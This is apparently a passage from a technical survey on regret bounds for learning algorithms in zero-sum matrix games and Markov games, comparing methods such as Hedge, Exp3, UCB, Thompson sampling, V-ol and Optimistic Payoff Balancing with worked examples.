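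If both players run the same suitable algorithm, the shortfall shrinks much faster. Maiti and colleagues cite a 2011 algorithm by Constantinos Daskalakis, Alan Deckelbaum and Anthony Kim whose Nash regret in such matches grows only like $(\ln T)^{3/2}$. Later algorithms use the payoffs from the last round as a forecast for the next one, which works well when both players change their mixtures gradually. According to *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026), these algorithms keep the total regret below a constant, however long the match lasts. The average mixtures then approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. These faster rates are useful for solving a game by self-play, but they do not carry over to an outside opponent, whose play may change abruptly.

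### Seeing only one's own payoff

In many games the learner never finds out what its other rows would have earned. A firm that sets a price, for example, sees only the sales at that price. This is called bandit feedback, and researchers studied it in games long before Hedge.

In 1968, Alfredo Baños showed that a player who does not know the payoff table can still average at least the value in the long run. In 1980, Nimrod Megiddo described a strategy for a player who knows only how many actions it has and sees only its own payoffs. In the limit, this strategy also secures whatever the player could have guaranteed with full knowledge of the game. Neither result bounds how much the player loses along the way.

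Exp3, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s, does limit those losses. It runs Hedge on estimated payoffs. If the learner plays a row with probability $p$ and receives $r$, Exp3 records $r/p$ for that row and 0 for the others. A payoff of 0.5 from a row that the learner plays a tenth of the time counts as 5. The estimate is correct on average, because Exp3 records the 5 only a tenth of the time, but its noise raises the bound on external regret to about $2.63\sqrt{nT\ln n}$. Over 10,000 rounds of G, the bound is 310 points, so Exp3 averages at least 0.469 per round.

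BL-WoLF, a framework that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed in 2003, evaluates a learner by the total it loses before it has learnt enough. This total loss is close to Nash regret as later papers use the term. The learner knows a family of games but not which one it is playing, while the opponent knows both the game and the learner's method. The learner's task is either to avoid losses or to learn quickly from them.

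### Optimism about the payoff table

Exp3 treats each row as a separate gamble and ignores the structure of the game. A learner that also sees the opponent's action can instead fill in the payoff table as it plays. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives the example of a network defender who does not know at first how likely each defence is to detect each kind of attack. The paper's algorithm adapts the upper confidence bound (UCB) method for slot machines, which adds a bonus to the estimate for any machine the gambler has seldom tried. For a game with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, each round goes as follows.

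1. For every cell of the table, look up the number of visits so far, $n_{ij}$, and the average payoff received there, $\bar A_{ij}$ (zero if there were no visits).
2. Add a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits: $\tilde A_{ij} = \bar A_{ij} + \sqrt{2\ln(2T^2nm)/\max(1,n_{ij})}$.
3. Compute an equilibrium strategy for the optimistic table $\tilde A$, as if it were the real one, and draw a row from it.
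4. Record the opponent's column and the payoff, which change the count and average for one cell.

With high probability, every entry of $\tilde A$ is at least as large as the true payoff, so the value of the optimistic table is at least $v$. The learner's strategy earns at least that value in the optimistic table, whatever the opponent does. Its real shortfall in a round is therefore no more than the amount by which $\tilde A$ overstates the payoff in the cell where play lands. That amount is roughly the bonus, which shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. Adding up the bonuses over all visits and all $nm$ cells gives a Nash regret of at most

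$$1 + 2\sqrt{nmT\,\ln(2nmT^2)} .$$

The opponent can prevent the learner from learning a column's payoffs by never playing that column. Overestimating those payoffs then adds nothing to the learner's regret, because it never receives them.

The bound is weak for short matches. For 10,000 rounds of G it is 1,812 points, which guarantees an average of only 0.319. Over a million rounds, the guaranteed average rises to 0.478. Ito and colleagues remark that the bound is worse than those for ordinary bandit algorithms, which do not use the opponent's actions.

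In experiments, however, the UCB algorithm did better than Exp3 in some games. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested it in rock-paper-scissors alongside K-learning, their method that derives its optimism from a prior distribution over payoffs. In self-play, both moved towards equilibrium far sooner than Exp3. In random 10×10 games, K-learning performed best, and the UCB algorithm did relatively poorly in self-play.

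They also tried a problem in which the learner had ten actions and the "opponent" was a random process that picked one of five outcomes and whose behavior changed every 50 rounds.

| Method | Average payoff | Share of rounds with a negative expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slot-machine UCB | 1.222 | 14.9% |
| Exp3 | 1.074 | 9.9% |
| UCB for payoff tables | 0.969 | 3.3% |
| K-learning | 0.900 | 0.9% |
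| Thompson sampling | 0.811 | 1.8% |

The methods designed for a hostile opponent earned less on average because this opponent was not hostile, but they rarely did badly. The choice of method here depends on how much a designer wants to avoid bad rounds.

### Why Thompson sampling fails

Thompson sampling is a popular alternative to UCB for slot machines. The learner keeps a probability distribution over what the payoffs might be, draws one possibility from it each round and plays the best strategy for that possibility. In a game, it draws a payoff table and plays an equilibrium strategy for that table. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that an informed opponent can make the method lose the same amount per round forever.

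Their example has one unknown payoff, $r$, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1 as far as the learner knows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $r$ | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose $r$ is 1. Row 1 is then better for the learner against either column, column 2 is better for the opponent against either row, and the value is 0. If $r$ were −1, the learner would do best to play each row half the time. Thompson sampling draws $r = 1$ and $r = -1$ equally often, so it plays row 2 in a quarter of rounds. An opponent that knows $r$ plays column 2 every time, and the learner loses 1 whenever it plays row 2. Over 10,000 rounds its Nash regret is 2,500. The learner never improves, because it could learn $r$ only if the opponent played column 1.

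An optimistic learner would assume that $r$ is high and settle on row 1, which is correct here. If $r$ were −1, this assumption would be wrong, but the opponent could profit only by playing column 1, which would reveal $r$. Thompson sampling sometimes assumes that $r$ is low, and an informed opponent can then exploit this without revealing $r$. With slot machines, no opponent can withhold information, so Thompson sampling has high regret in a round only if it is also learning something useful. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that Thompson sampling did well in self-play, where neither side knew more than the other, but did much worse in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always chose the best reply.

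### Small errors in the mixture

The regret of a good slot-machine algorithm grows only like $\ln T$, because once the gambler has identified the best machine, they can play it forever without making more mistakes. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, the learner must find both the right rows and the right probabilities for playing them, and it never knows the payoffs exactly. Maiti and colleagues show that, as a result, the Nash regret of most standard methods grows like $\sqrt T$ in some simple 2×2 games.

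Hedge fails in this way on G. Against an opponent that plays (1/2, 1/2), both rows earn 0.5 on average, and Maiti and colleagues consider a learner that then plays them equally often. Suppose the opponent shifts slightly towards column 1, to $(1/2+\varepsilon,\, 1/2-\varepsilon)$. Row 1 now earns $0.5+\varepsilon/2$ and row 2 earns $0.5-\varepsilon$, so the even mixture earns $0.5-\varepsilon/4$. If $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, the difference between the rows is too small for the learner to detect reliably in $T$ rounds, so it keeps mixing almost evenly. Its total shortfall is of order $T\varepsilon$, or $\sqrt T$. Maiti and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 1/(100\sqrt T)$, for which an even mixture falls short by $\sqrt T/400$ in total. This is only a quarter of a point over 10,000 rounds, so the example matters for how fast the shortfall grows, not for its size.

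Hedge's flaw is that it uses only what each row earned, not which column the opponent played. A learner that had the payoff table and observed the opponent favouring column 1 could use the fact that row 1 earns 0.75 against that column and row 2 earns nothing.

Estimating the table and playing its equilibrium strategy in every round also fails, even if the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole table after each round. The following pair of tables, where $k$ is small, adapts the construction of Maiti and colleagues to G.

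| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $0.75 \mp 0.75k$ | $0.25 \pm 0.75k$ |
| Row 2 | $\mp 0.75k$ | $1 \pm 0.75k$ |

The upper signs make one table and the lower signs the other. Both have a value of 0.5, but the correct probability of row 1 is $2/3+k$ in one and $2/3-k$ in the other. Any mixture the learner plays is therefore at least $k$ away from the correct one in at least one table. In that table, an opponent who knows the payoffs can make the learner lose at least $0.75k$ a round relative to the value. With $k = 0.001$, the two tables differ by 0.0015 in each entry. If single observations have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average of 10,000 of them still has an error of about 0.004, so the learner can hardly tell which table it faces. It loses about 7.5 points over 10,000 rounds. In a longer match of $T$ rounds, $k$ must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ to keep the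 tables hard to tell apart, so the total loss grows like $\sqrt T$.

The optimistic algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues uses the opponent's column choices but adapts too slowly. The counterexample is a game with payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its value is 2/9, and each player's equilibrium strategy is (1/3, 2/3). The opponent plays close to equilibrium for the first half of the match, so the learner visits the cell in row 2 and column 2 most often and gives it the smallest bonus. This distorts the optimistic table and leads the learner to play row 1 too rarely. The opponent then switches to column 1, where only row 1 has a nonzero payoff.

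In a match of a million rounds, the learner plays row 1 with probability about 0.3256 at the switch instead of 0.3333, and so loses 0.005 a round. The bonuses depend on hundreds of thousands of past visits, so new rounds barely change them. After another 10,000 rounds the probability has risen only to 0.3264, and the learner has lost about 49 points since the switch. Maiti and colleagues prove that the total loss grows like $\sqrt{T\ln T}$.

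### Following the opponent's columns

The opponent can exploit a small error in the learner's mixture only by favouring one column. If the learner notices this, it can shift its mixture to earn more against that column. Maiti and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea for learners that see the opponent's column and a noisy copy of the whole payoff table.

The learner begins by playing the equilibrium strategy of its estimated table until it is confident which rows and columns the real equilibrium uses. This takes a number of rounds proportional to $\ln T$. The learner then drops the other rows and freezes its estimate of the table. After each subsequent round, it shifts probability towards the rows that do better against the column it has just seen. It keeps its mixture close to the estimated one, within a range about as wide as the uncertainty in the estimate.

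Suppose the learner has seen 10,000 rounds of G and estimates the probability of row 1 as 0.664 instead of 0.6667. If we leave out the algorithm's safety factors, the allowed range is about 0.6573 to 0.6707, and the probability rises by 0.00005 each time the opponent plays column 1. If the learner starts at the bottom of the range and the opponent always plays column 1, the opponent gains about two thirds of a point relative to the value in the first 187 rounds. The probability then passes 0.6667 and the learner earns more than the value, by 0.003 a round once it reaches the top of the range. A learner that stayed at 0.664 would earn 0.002 a round less than the value, a loss of 20 points over the next 10,000 rounds.

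The opponent can switch to column 2 when the probability gets too high. The learner then lowers it again, and its gains and losses nearly cancel over the full round trip. The opponent can gain at most order $\ln T$ in each run of the procedure. The learner starts a new run with a fresh estimate each time the number of rounds doubles, which happens about $\ln T$ times, so its total Nash regret is at most of order $(\ln T)^2$. The constant factor depends on the game and, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of actions used in equilibrium.

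Maiti and colleagues tested this algorithm on diagonal tables with 10 to 100 rows, in matches of up to 10 million rounds against an opponent that always chose the best reply. The regret of Hedge and of the estimated equilibrium strategy grew at a rate approaching $\sqrt T$, while the new algorithm's regret grew more and more slowly. They saw no exponential increase in its regret with the number of rows.

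They could prove a similar result under bandit feedback only for 2×2 games. With this feedback, the learner sees one cell of the payoff table per round, and the opponent chooses that cell's column. In a larger game, the opponent can play some columns often and others very rarely, which leaves the learner much less certain about some parts of the table than others.

### What hidden actions cost

A learner cannot follow the opponent's columns if it does not see them. Maiti and colleagues mention two ride-sharing firms, each of which may see the result of its rival's decisions but not how the rival matched riders with drivers. Ito and colleagues give a very simple game in which not seeing the opponent's columns leads to high regret.

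| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The entries are average payoffs. In each round the learner wins or loses 1, so an entry of 0 means a fair coin toss and −1 means a certain loss. The value of the game is 0, and playing row 1 guarantees it on average, but the learner does not know which row is safe.

Suppose the opponent plays column 2 in one round out of 100. Row 2 then loses 0.01 a round on average. After 5,000 rounds with each row, the random error in the difference between the rows' average payoffs is about 0.02, so the learner cannot reliably tell the rows apart. If the learner splits its play evenly over 10,000 rounds, it loses about 50 points. For longer matches, the opponent plays column 2 more rarely, and the loss grows like $\sqrt T$.

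A learner that saw which column the opponent played could ignore the 9,900 rounds of column 1. In the other 100 rounds, row 2 always loses and row 1 loses half the time. About a dozen of those rounds would be enough to tell the rows apart.

Hidden actions are less of a problem in games with a strict saddle point, where either player would lose by being the only one to move away from it. Ito and colleagues show that an existing bandit algorithm called Tsallis-INF, a relative of Exp3, then has regret of order $\ln T$ against any opponent, even though it sees only its own payoffs. The opponent can confuse the learner only by leaving its saddle-point column. Each time it does, the learner's saddle-point row earns at least a fixed amount more than the value, and these gains offset most of the loss that the confusion causes. The constant in front of $\ln T$ is large if either player would lose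 very little by deviating.

For games in general, Ito and colleagues measure the learner's shortfall from the lower baseline mentioned in the previous section, which is what the learner can guarantee without mixing. They call this shortfall pure-strategy maximin regret. It equals Nash regret in a game with a saddle point. In games like G, which have no saddle point, the baseline is easy to reach. In G it is 0.25 a round, while the value is 0.5, so Exp3's guarantee of 4,690 points over 10,000 rounds is far above the 2,500 required. Ito and colleagues note that in any game without a saddle point, an algorithm whose external regret is of order $\sqrt T$ eventually overtakes the baseline, because the value exceeds it by a fixed amount every round.

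They also analyse a learner that does see the opponent's actions. Their algorithm, Maximin-UCB, builds an optimistic table much as O'Donoghue and colleagues do, but plays the single row with the best worst case. Its pure-strategy maximin regret is of order $\ln T$ in every game. This also bounds Nash regret when some single row is an equilibrium strategy, so it does not cover games where the learner needs to mix.

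### Optimistic Payoff Balancing

In September 2026, Zhang settled the question that Maiti and colleagues had left open. His algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, has Nash regret of order $(\ln T)^2$ in every finite game under bandit feedback, as long as the learner sees the opponent's actions. The result holds against any opponent, even when the game has many equilibria.

The algorithm first fills in the table, where payoffs lie between −1 and 1. It assigns 1, the highest possible payoff, to any cell with fewer than $h$ visits, and uses the average payoff for every other cell. The loss from this optimism is limited because play can reach each cell only $h$ times before the algorithm switches to its average payoff.

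The learner next chooses a strategy to adjust from. If a game has several equilibrium strategies, some may give no weight to a row that others use, and a learner that starts from one of those strategies cannot reduce that row's probability. Zhang's algorithm therefore picks a strategy from the middle of those that are nearly optimal for the estimated table, which leaves room to move in every useful direction. It then drops the rows that have almost no weight in that strategy.

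Finally, the algorithm adjusts the mixture after each column it sees, as Maiti and colleagues do. Because the learner knows some columns better than others, the algorithm works with differences between the payoffs of two columns, starting with the columns it has seen most. It uses a new difference only if a test shows that the difference is not just noise and does not follow from those already chosen. The range of each adjustment depends on how uncertain that difference is. G has only one difference, between columns 1 and 2, so the learner only moves its probability of row 1 up or down.

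Zhang's proof compares the learner's losses from errors in its payoff table with its gains from the opponent's imbalance. An opponent that keeps its columns in balance gives the learner the data it needs to correct the table. If the opponent favours some columns to withhold data, the learner's adjustments start to earn more than the value, and those gains make up for the losses from the remaining errors.

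The result is about very long matches. The algorithm plays in separate runs of 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion rounds, starting afresh each time. The table below compares one part of Zhang's bound for G, the part for filling in the payoff table during a run, with the whole bound for the method of O'Donoghue and colleagues over the same number of rounds.

| Rounds | Visits needed per cell, $h$ | Cost of filling in the table | Bound for the UCB method |
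|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 4,982 | 9,964 | about 5,000 |
| 4.3 billion | 17,773 | 35,546 | about 1.8 million |

The older method has the better guarantee for 65,536 rounds. The new method's guarantee is much better for 4.3 billion rounds, provided that the rest of its regret is not too large. The size of the rest depends on a constant that is finite for every game, but Zhang does not calculate it.

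### The guarantees compared

The rates below hold against any opponent. They omit constants that depend on the game, and the UCB row also omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | What the learner sees each round | Games | Nash regret grows at most like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge (Freund and Schapire) | What every row would have earned | Any | $\sqrt{T\ln n}$ |
| Exp3 (Auer and colleagues) | Its own payoff | Any | $\sqrt{nT\ln n}$ |
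| Tsallis-INF (Ito and colleagues) | Its own payoff | Strict saddle point | $\ln T$ |
| UCB for payoff tables (O'Donoghue and colleagues) | Its own payoff and the opponent's action | Any | $\sqrt{nmT}$ |
| Maximin-UCB (Ito and colleagues) | Its own payoff and the opponent's action | A single row is an equilibrium strategy | $\ln T$ |
| Adjustment around an estimate (Maiti and colleagues) | The whole table, with noise, and the opponent's action | Any | $(\ln T)^2$ |
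| The same, for bandit feedback (Maiti and colleagues) | Its own payoff and the opponent's action | 2×2 | $(\ln T)^2$ |
| Optimistic Payoff Balancing (Zhang) | Its own payoff and the opponent's action | Any | $(\ln T)^2$ |

The logarithmic rates are impossible for external regret, because an unpredictable opponent can make it grow like $\sqrt T$ even when the learner knows the payoffs, as the previous section explained. The $\sqrt T$ in Nash regret comes from not knowing the payoffs, which the learner can overcome.

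The methods with the lowest Nash regret can earn less against a weak opponent. In G, for example, Zhang's algorithm ends up close to the equilibrium strategy, so it misses the extra payoff that Hedge earns. Maiti and colleagues left open whether a single algorithm can keep its Nash regret polylogarithmic (at most some power of $\ln T$) and its external regret of order $\sqrt T$.

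## Games that move between states

All the learning methods described so far assume a single fixed payoff table. In many contests the situation changes during play, as the score does in tennis or the position does in chess. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced a model of such contests, which researchers now call a Markov game. The game is always in one of several states, which both players can see, and each state has its own payoff table. The players choose their actions simultaneously, and the two actions together set the learner's payoff and the probability of moving to each possible next state. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) point out in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* that turn-based games such as Go also fit the model, because in each state the player who is waiting can have a single action that does nothing.

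In most of the research, the learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and the game returns to a starting state after each episode.

### The value of each state

A policy gives a mixed strategy for every state and step. The value of state $s$ at step $h$, written $V_h(s)$, is the highest expected total payoff that the learner can guarantee from there to the end of the episode. One can compute it by working backwards. At the last step nothing follows, so each state's value is the ordinary value of its payoff table. At an earlier step, one adds to each entry of the table the expected value of the next state, then solves the new table as if it were a single game. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, write the two stages as

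$$Q_h(s,i,j) = r_h(s,i,j) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_h(s) = \max_p \min_q \sum_{i,j} p_i\, Q_h(s,i,j)\, q_j ,$$

where $r_h$ is the immediate payoff, $s'$ is the next state and $V_{H+1}$ is zero.

Suppose an episode has two steps and starts in a state where the players play G. If the learner plays row 2 and the opponent plays column 2, the learner receives a payoff of 1 and the game moves to a second state, where the players play rock-paper-scissors. After any other pair of actions, the game stays in the first state. At step 2, the first state has value 0.5 and the second has value 0. This gives the following table for step 1.

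| Step 1, including the value of step 2 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Row 2 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

This table has no saddle point, so the formula for 2×2 games gives its value, 0.875. Two separate rounds of G would be worth 1, so the possibility of ending up in rock-paper-scissors lowers the value by 0.125. At step 1 the learner now plays each row half the time, which means it plays row 2 more often than in G alone, even though that row can lead to the worse state. If it kept to (2/3, 1/3), the opponent would play column 2 every time and hold it to about 0.833.

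An equilibrium policy computed in this way is a Markov policy, meaning that it depends only on the current state and step. A general policy may depend on everything that has happened in the episode. The minimax theorem for a single table does not automatically extend to these games because, as Qinghua Liu and colleagues note, the expected total is not linear in a player's policy. What the learner does at step 1 affects how often its choices at step 2 matter. The backward calculation avoids this difficulty by applying the theorem to one state at a time.

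### Regret over episodes

Let $s_k$ be the starting state of episode $k$, and let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the policies that the learner and the opponent use in it. Nash regret adds up the shortfall from the value over the episodes:

$$R^N_K = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_1(s_k) - V_1^{p_k,q_k}(s_k)\big)\Big],$$

where $V_1^{p_k,q_k}(s_k)$ is the learner's expected total for the episode. In the example, a learner that plays (2/3, 1/3) at step 1 and plays correctly at step 2 can lose about 42 points over 1,000 episodes. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026)) uses the same measure and remarks that the opponent's regret is simply the negative of the learner's.

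In these games, the benchmark for external regret is the best single policy in hindsight. This benchmark is far harder to approach than the one for a single payoff table, because there are so many policies. If each of ten steps has ten possible states, and the learner has ten actions in each state, there are $10^{100}$ deterministic policies, so running Exp3 with each policy as a row would be infeasible.

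### Why the best policy in hindsight is out of reach

No algorithm can avoid the problem if the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that in some games every learner's external regret is at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\big\}.$$

The regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there are about $2^H$ of them. The games are small, with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

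The construction works like a combination lock. At every step the game is in one of two states, one right and one wrong, and the opponent randomly chooses which is which in each episode. In the right state, one of the learner's two actions leads to the right state at the next step, and the other puts the learner in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. The correct action depends on the state the learner sees and on one digit of a secret combination. The combination never changes, so a single fixed policy opens the lock in every episode.

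The learner cannot find this policy step by step, because the opponent labels the states at random and the next state looks like a fair coin toss whether the last action was right or wrong. The only useful information is the payoff at the end, which is higher only if every action was correct. With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, so a learner that tries a new one in each of 10,000 episodes has less than a 1% chance of finding the right one. If we simplify the payoff to 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise, the learner's external regret is almost certainly 10,000.

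The learner can miss 10,000 points in this game and still have zero Nash regret. The opponent could have declared whichever state the learner reached at the end to be the wrong one, so the learner can guarantee nothing and the value of the game is 0. Tian and colleagues use this hardness result to justify the value as their benchmark. Their argument is practical, since a learner can reach the value in a reasonable number of episodes.

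The obstacle remains even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. For example, an opponent could follow the same general policy in every episode, playing the same column at every step but the last, and a generous column at the last step only if the learner's actions all match a secret combination. The learner sees every column but still has to guess the whole combination. Qinghua Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ for opponents that follow one fixed general policy, even in a game of constant size. They also prove nearly the same bound for an opponent that picks at random from only $H$ Markov policies at the start of each episode, without the learner knowing which one it faces.

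### Earning the value without seeing the opponent's actions

A learner that cannot see the opponent's actions cannot fill in the payoff tables or learn how the game moves between states, however long it plays. Tian and colleagues' algorithm, V-ol, does not need this knowledge. It keeps one optimistic estimate of the value for each state and step, and runs a bandit algorithm much like Exp3 in each state. Each time play reaches a state, V-ol does the following.

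1. Draw an action from the current mixture for that state, and observe the payoff and the next state.
2. Add the payoff to the estimated value of the next state. This sum is the action's score.
3. Move the state's own estimate towards the score plus a small bonus, which shrinks as visits accumulate.
4. Update the mixture as Exp3 would, using the score as the payoff.

The scores in a state can drift, because the opponent may change its policy and the estimates for later states keep changing too. V-ol therefore gives recent visits more weight than old ones. A parameter $g \ge 1$ sets how much more. With $S$ possible states at each step and $n$ actions for the learner, the Nash regret is at most of order

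$$\sqrt{g H^5 S n K} + \frac{KH}{g} + H^2 S ,$$

leaving out logarithms. The $\sqrt{g}$ term is the cost of noise, since a learner that forgets quickly averages over fewer visits. The $1/g$ term is the cost of relying on old information. At $g = 1$, the setting that suits self-play, the bound grows in proportion to $K$ and so guarantees nothing. Choosing $g$ to balance the two gives

$$R^N_K \lesssim H^2 (Sn)^{1/3} K^{2/3} .$$

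This was the first bound in this setting under which the regret per episode shrinks to zero. But halving the guaranteed regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes, whereas a bound of order $\sqrt K$ would need only four times as many. Tian and colleagues also observe that V-ol does much better than the bound against a weak opponent. Its optimistic estimates then stay well above the game's true value, and the proof shows that the learner's payoff keeps up with them.

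Whether $K^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate remained open for six years. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* with a bound of order $\sqrt K$. They also explain why methods like V-ol don't reach this rate.

Suppose that in each of a million episodes the learner reaches the same state at step 2, where it has only one action. The opponent lets it earn 1 there in the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. By the end, the running average of the payoffs has fallen only to 0.99. The learner relies on that average when it chooses at step 1, so over the last 10,000 episodes it overestimates what follows by more than 9,900 points in total. A learner that averaged only the latest $W$ visits would notice the change sooner, but it would have to keep relearning from noisy data. Over $K$ episodes, the loss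 from the delay is of order $W$ and the loss from the noise is of order $K/\sqrt W$. With a million episodes they balance at $W$ = 10,000, where both are 10,000, or $K^{2/3}$. Junyan Liu and colleagues prove that one algorithm of this family, with a fixed rate of forgetting, has regret of that order in some game.

Their new algorithm keeps a long list of candidate tables, each a guess at the value of every state, and attaches a set of mixed strategies to each table. It raises or lowers each candidate's weight based on payoffs over complete episodes. In each state, it blends the candidates' strategies using weights that may differ from state to state. It chooses these blending weights so that the predictions at successive steps stay consistent with what the blended policy earns.

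The list is too long for anyone to run the algorithm, even on a small game. With ten states in all, two steps and 1,000 episodes, it may hold up to about $10^{33}$ tables. The result shows that the data suffice for a rate of $\sqrt K$, but leaves open whether a practical algorithm can achieve it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) had already reached $\sqrt K$, also with heavy computation, but against a lower baseline in which the opponent sees the learner's action before replying.

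### What the learner gains by seeing the opponent's actions

A learner that sees the opponent's actions can estimate its payoff and the probabilities of the next state for every state and pair of actions. It can then plan backwards using optimistic versions of these estimates, as O'Donoghue and colleagues did for a single payoff table. Xie and colleagues do this for games with very many states, if the payoffs and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of $d$ features. Their regret bound depends on $d$ and not on the number of states. Tian and colleagues restate this bound for games with an ordinary table of states and actions, and add a bound for Q-ol, a simpler method that updates its estimates one visit at a time.

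In the table below, $m$ is the number of actions the opponent has. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Does the learner see the opponent's actions? | Nash regret grows at most like |
|---|---|---|
| V-ol (2020) | No | $H^2 (Sn)^{1/3} K^{2/3}$ |
| Weighted candidate tables (2026) | No | $H^{5/2} S \sqrt{nK}$ |
| Optimistic value iteration (2020) | Yes | $H^2 \sqrt{S^3 n^3 m^3 K}$ |
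| Q-ol (2020) | Yes | $\sqrt{H^5 S n m K}$ |

When the learner sees the opponent's actions, a computationally efficient algorithm improves the rate from $K^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt K$. But the bounds then depend on the number of opponent actions, $m$, because the learner has to fill in a column for each one. In a game with ten steps, ten states per step and ten actions for each player, the bound for V-ol is smaller than the one for Q-ol until about 100 million episodes.

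The difference is much greater if there are several opponents. Tian and colleagues treat them as a single opponent whose actions are all the combinations of the individual opponents' actions. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations, and Q-ol's bound then becomes smaller than V-ol's only after about $10^{20}$ episodes. The benchmark is then what the learner can guarantee if everyone else colludes against it, as in the three-player voting game.

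Junyan Liu and colleagues describe low external regret as well established for learners that see the opponent's actions, but the results they cite, including that of Xie and colleagues, measure regret against the value. The lower bound with the silent combination-checker rules out stronger guarantees in general.

### Games without episodes

Some games, such as competition between two firms in a market, never restart. Each round begins in the state where the last one ended, and a bad state can last. The value of such a game is the highest long-run average payoff per round that the learner can guarantee.

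Suppose the first state has two doors. Behind one, the players play G forever. Behind the other, the learner earns nothing and can leave only if the opponent lets it, and the opponent never does. A learner that knew the game would take the door to G and average 0.5 a round. One that doesn't know which door leads to G will choose wrongly half the time, so its expected Nash regret over 10,000 rounds is 2,500, and it keeps growing by 0.25 a round. In a game with episodes, the same mistake affects only one episode, and the learner can try the other door in the next.

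To rule out such traps, Wei and colleagues assume that whatever fixed policy the opponent follows, the learner has some way to get from any state to any other in a limited time. In symbols, the game has a finite diameter

$$D = \max_{s,s'} \; \max_{q} \; \min_{p} \; T^{p,q}_{s \to s'} ,$$

where $T^{p,q}_{s \to s'}$ is the expected number of rounds to reach $s'$ from $s$ under policies $p$ and $q$. The opponent can still delay the learner. If the learner can leave the bad state with probability 1/100 in each round whatever the opponent does, a wrong door costs it about 50 points and not a fixed share of all future rounds. Under this assumption, the game has a single average value that does not depend on the starting state.

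Wei and colleagues' method, UCSG, is for learners that see the opponent's actions. It keeps a set of transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, picks the most favourable game in that set, and plays a maximin policy for it until the number of visits to some state and pair of actions has doubled. It then repeats these steps with the new data. With $S$ states, the Nash regret is at most of order $(D S^2 nm T^2)^{1/3}$, again a two-thirds rate. They obtain a $\sqrt T$ rate only by assuming that play reaches every state within $D$ rounds on average, whatever either player does. This condition is much stronger, since the learner then explores the game without trying to.

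Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, achieve $\sqrt T$ regret with finite diameter as the only condition on the game. Their method is a form of Thompson sampling, which an informed opponent can exploit indefinitely even in a game with a single payoff table. They avoid this problem by averaging the regret over a prior distribution of games and assuming that the opponent's strategy may depend on the history but not on which game was drawn. Their guarantee therefore does not cover an opponent who knows the game better than the learner does, while the slower guarantee of Wei and colleagues does.

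*Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (Cravic, Gast and Gaujal, 2023) gives a method that never estimates the transition probabilities, so it needs much less memory and computation. Its expected regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ under the same assumption.

### Benchmarks between the value and the best policy in hindsight

Despite the hardness results, a learner can sometimes compete with a benchmark above the value, for instance when it gets more information. Qinghua Liu and colleagues suppose that the opponent reveals its whole policy at the end of each episode. The learner can then estimate what each of its own policies would have earned in that episode, which is close to full feedback. The regret of a learner like Hedge depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, which is about 230 for $10^{100}$ policies. The algorithm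 of Liu and colleagues has external regret of order $\sqrt{H^4 S^2 nm K}$ against the best Markov policy, whatever general policies the opponent uses.

If the baseline also includes general policies, the opponent must also choose from a small set of policies, or the exponential lower bound returns. Even if the learner knows the game, and the opponent draws its policies at random from a short list that the learner also knows, keeping external regret low is computationally hard. The guarantees also require the opponent to reveal its policies, which few real opponents would do.

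*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises the benchmark only as far as the opponent's actual play allows. Its benchmark is the value of a restricted game in which the opponent, in each state, may use only the mixed strategies it used there in some episode. The learner's empirical Nash-value regret is its shortfall from this value. For example, if the opponent in G alternates between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), the restricted game allows it only those two strategies.

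| Benchmark | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Value of G | 0.5 |
| Value against the two mixtures actually used | 0.55 |
| Best single strategy in hindsight | 0.6 |

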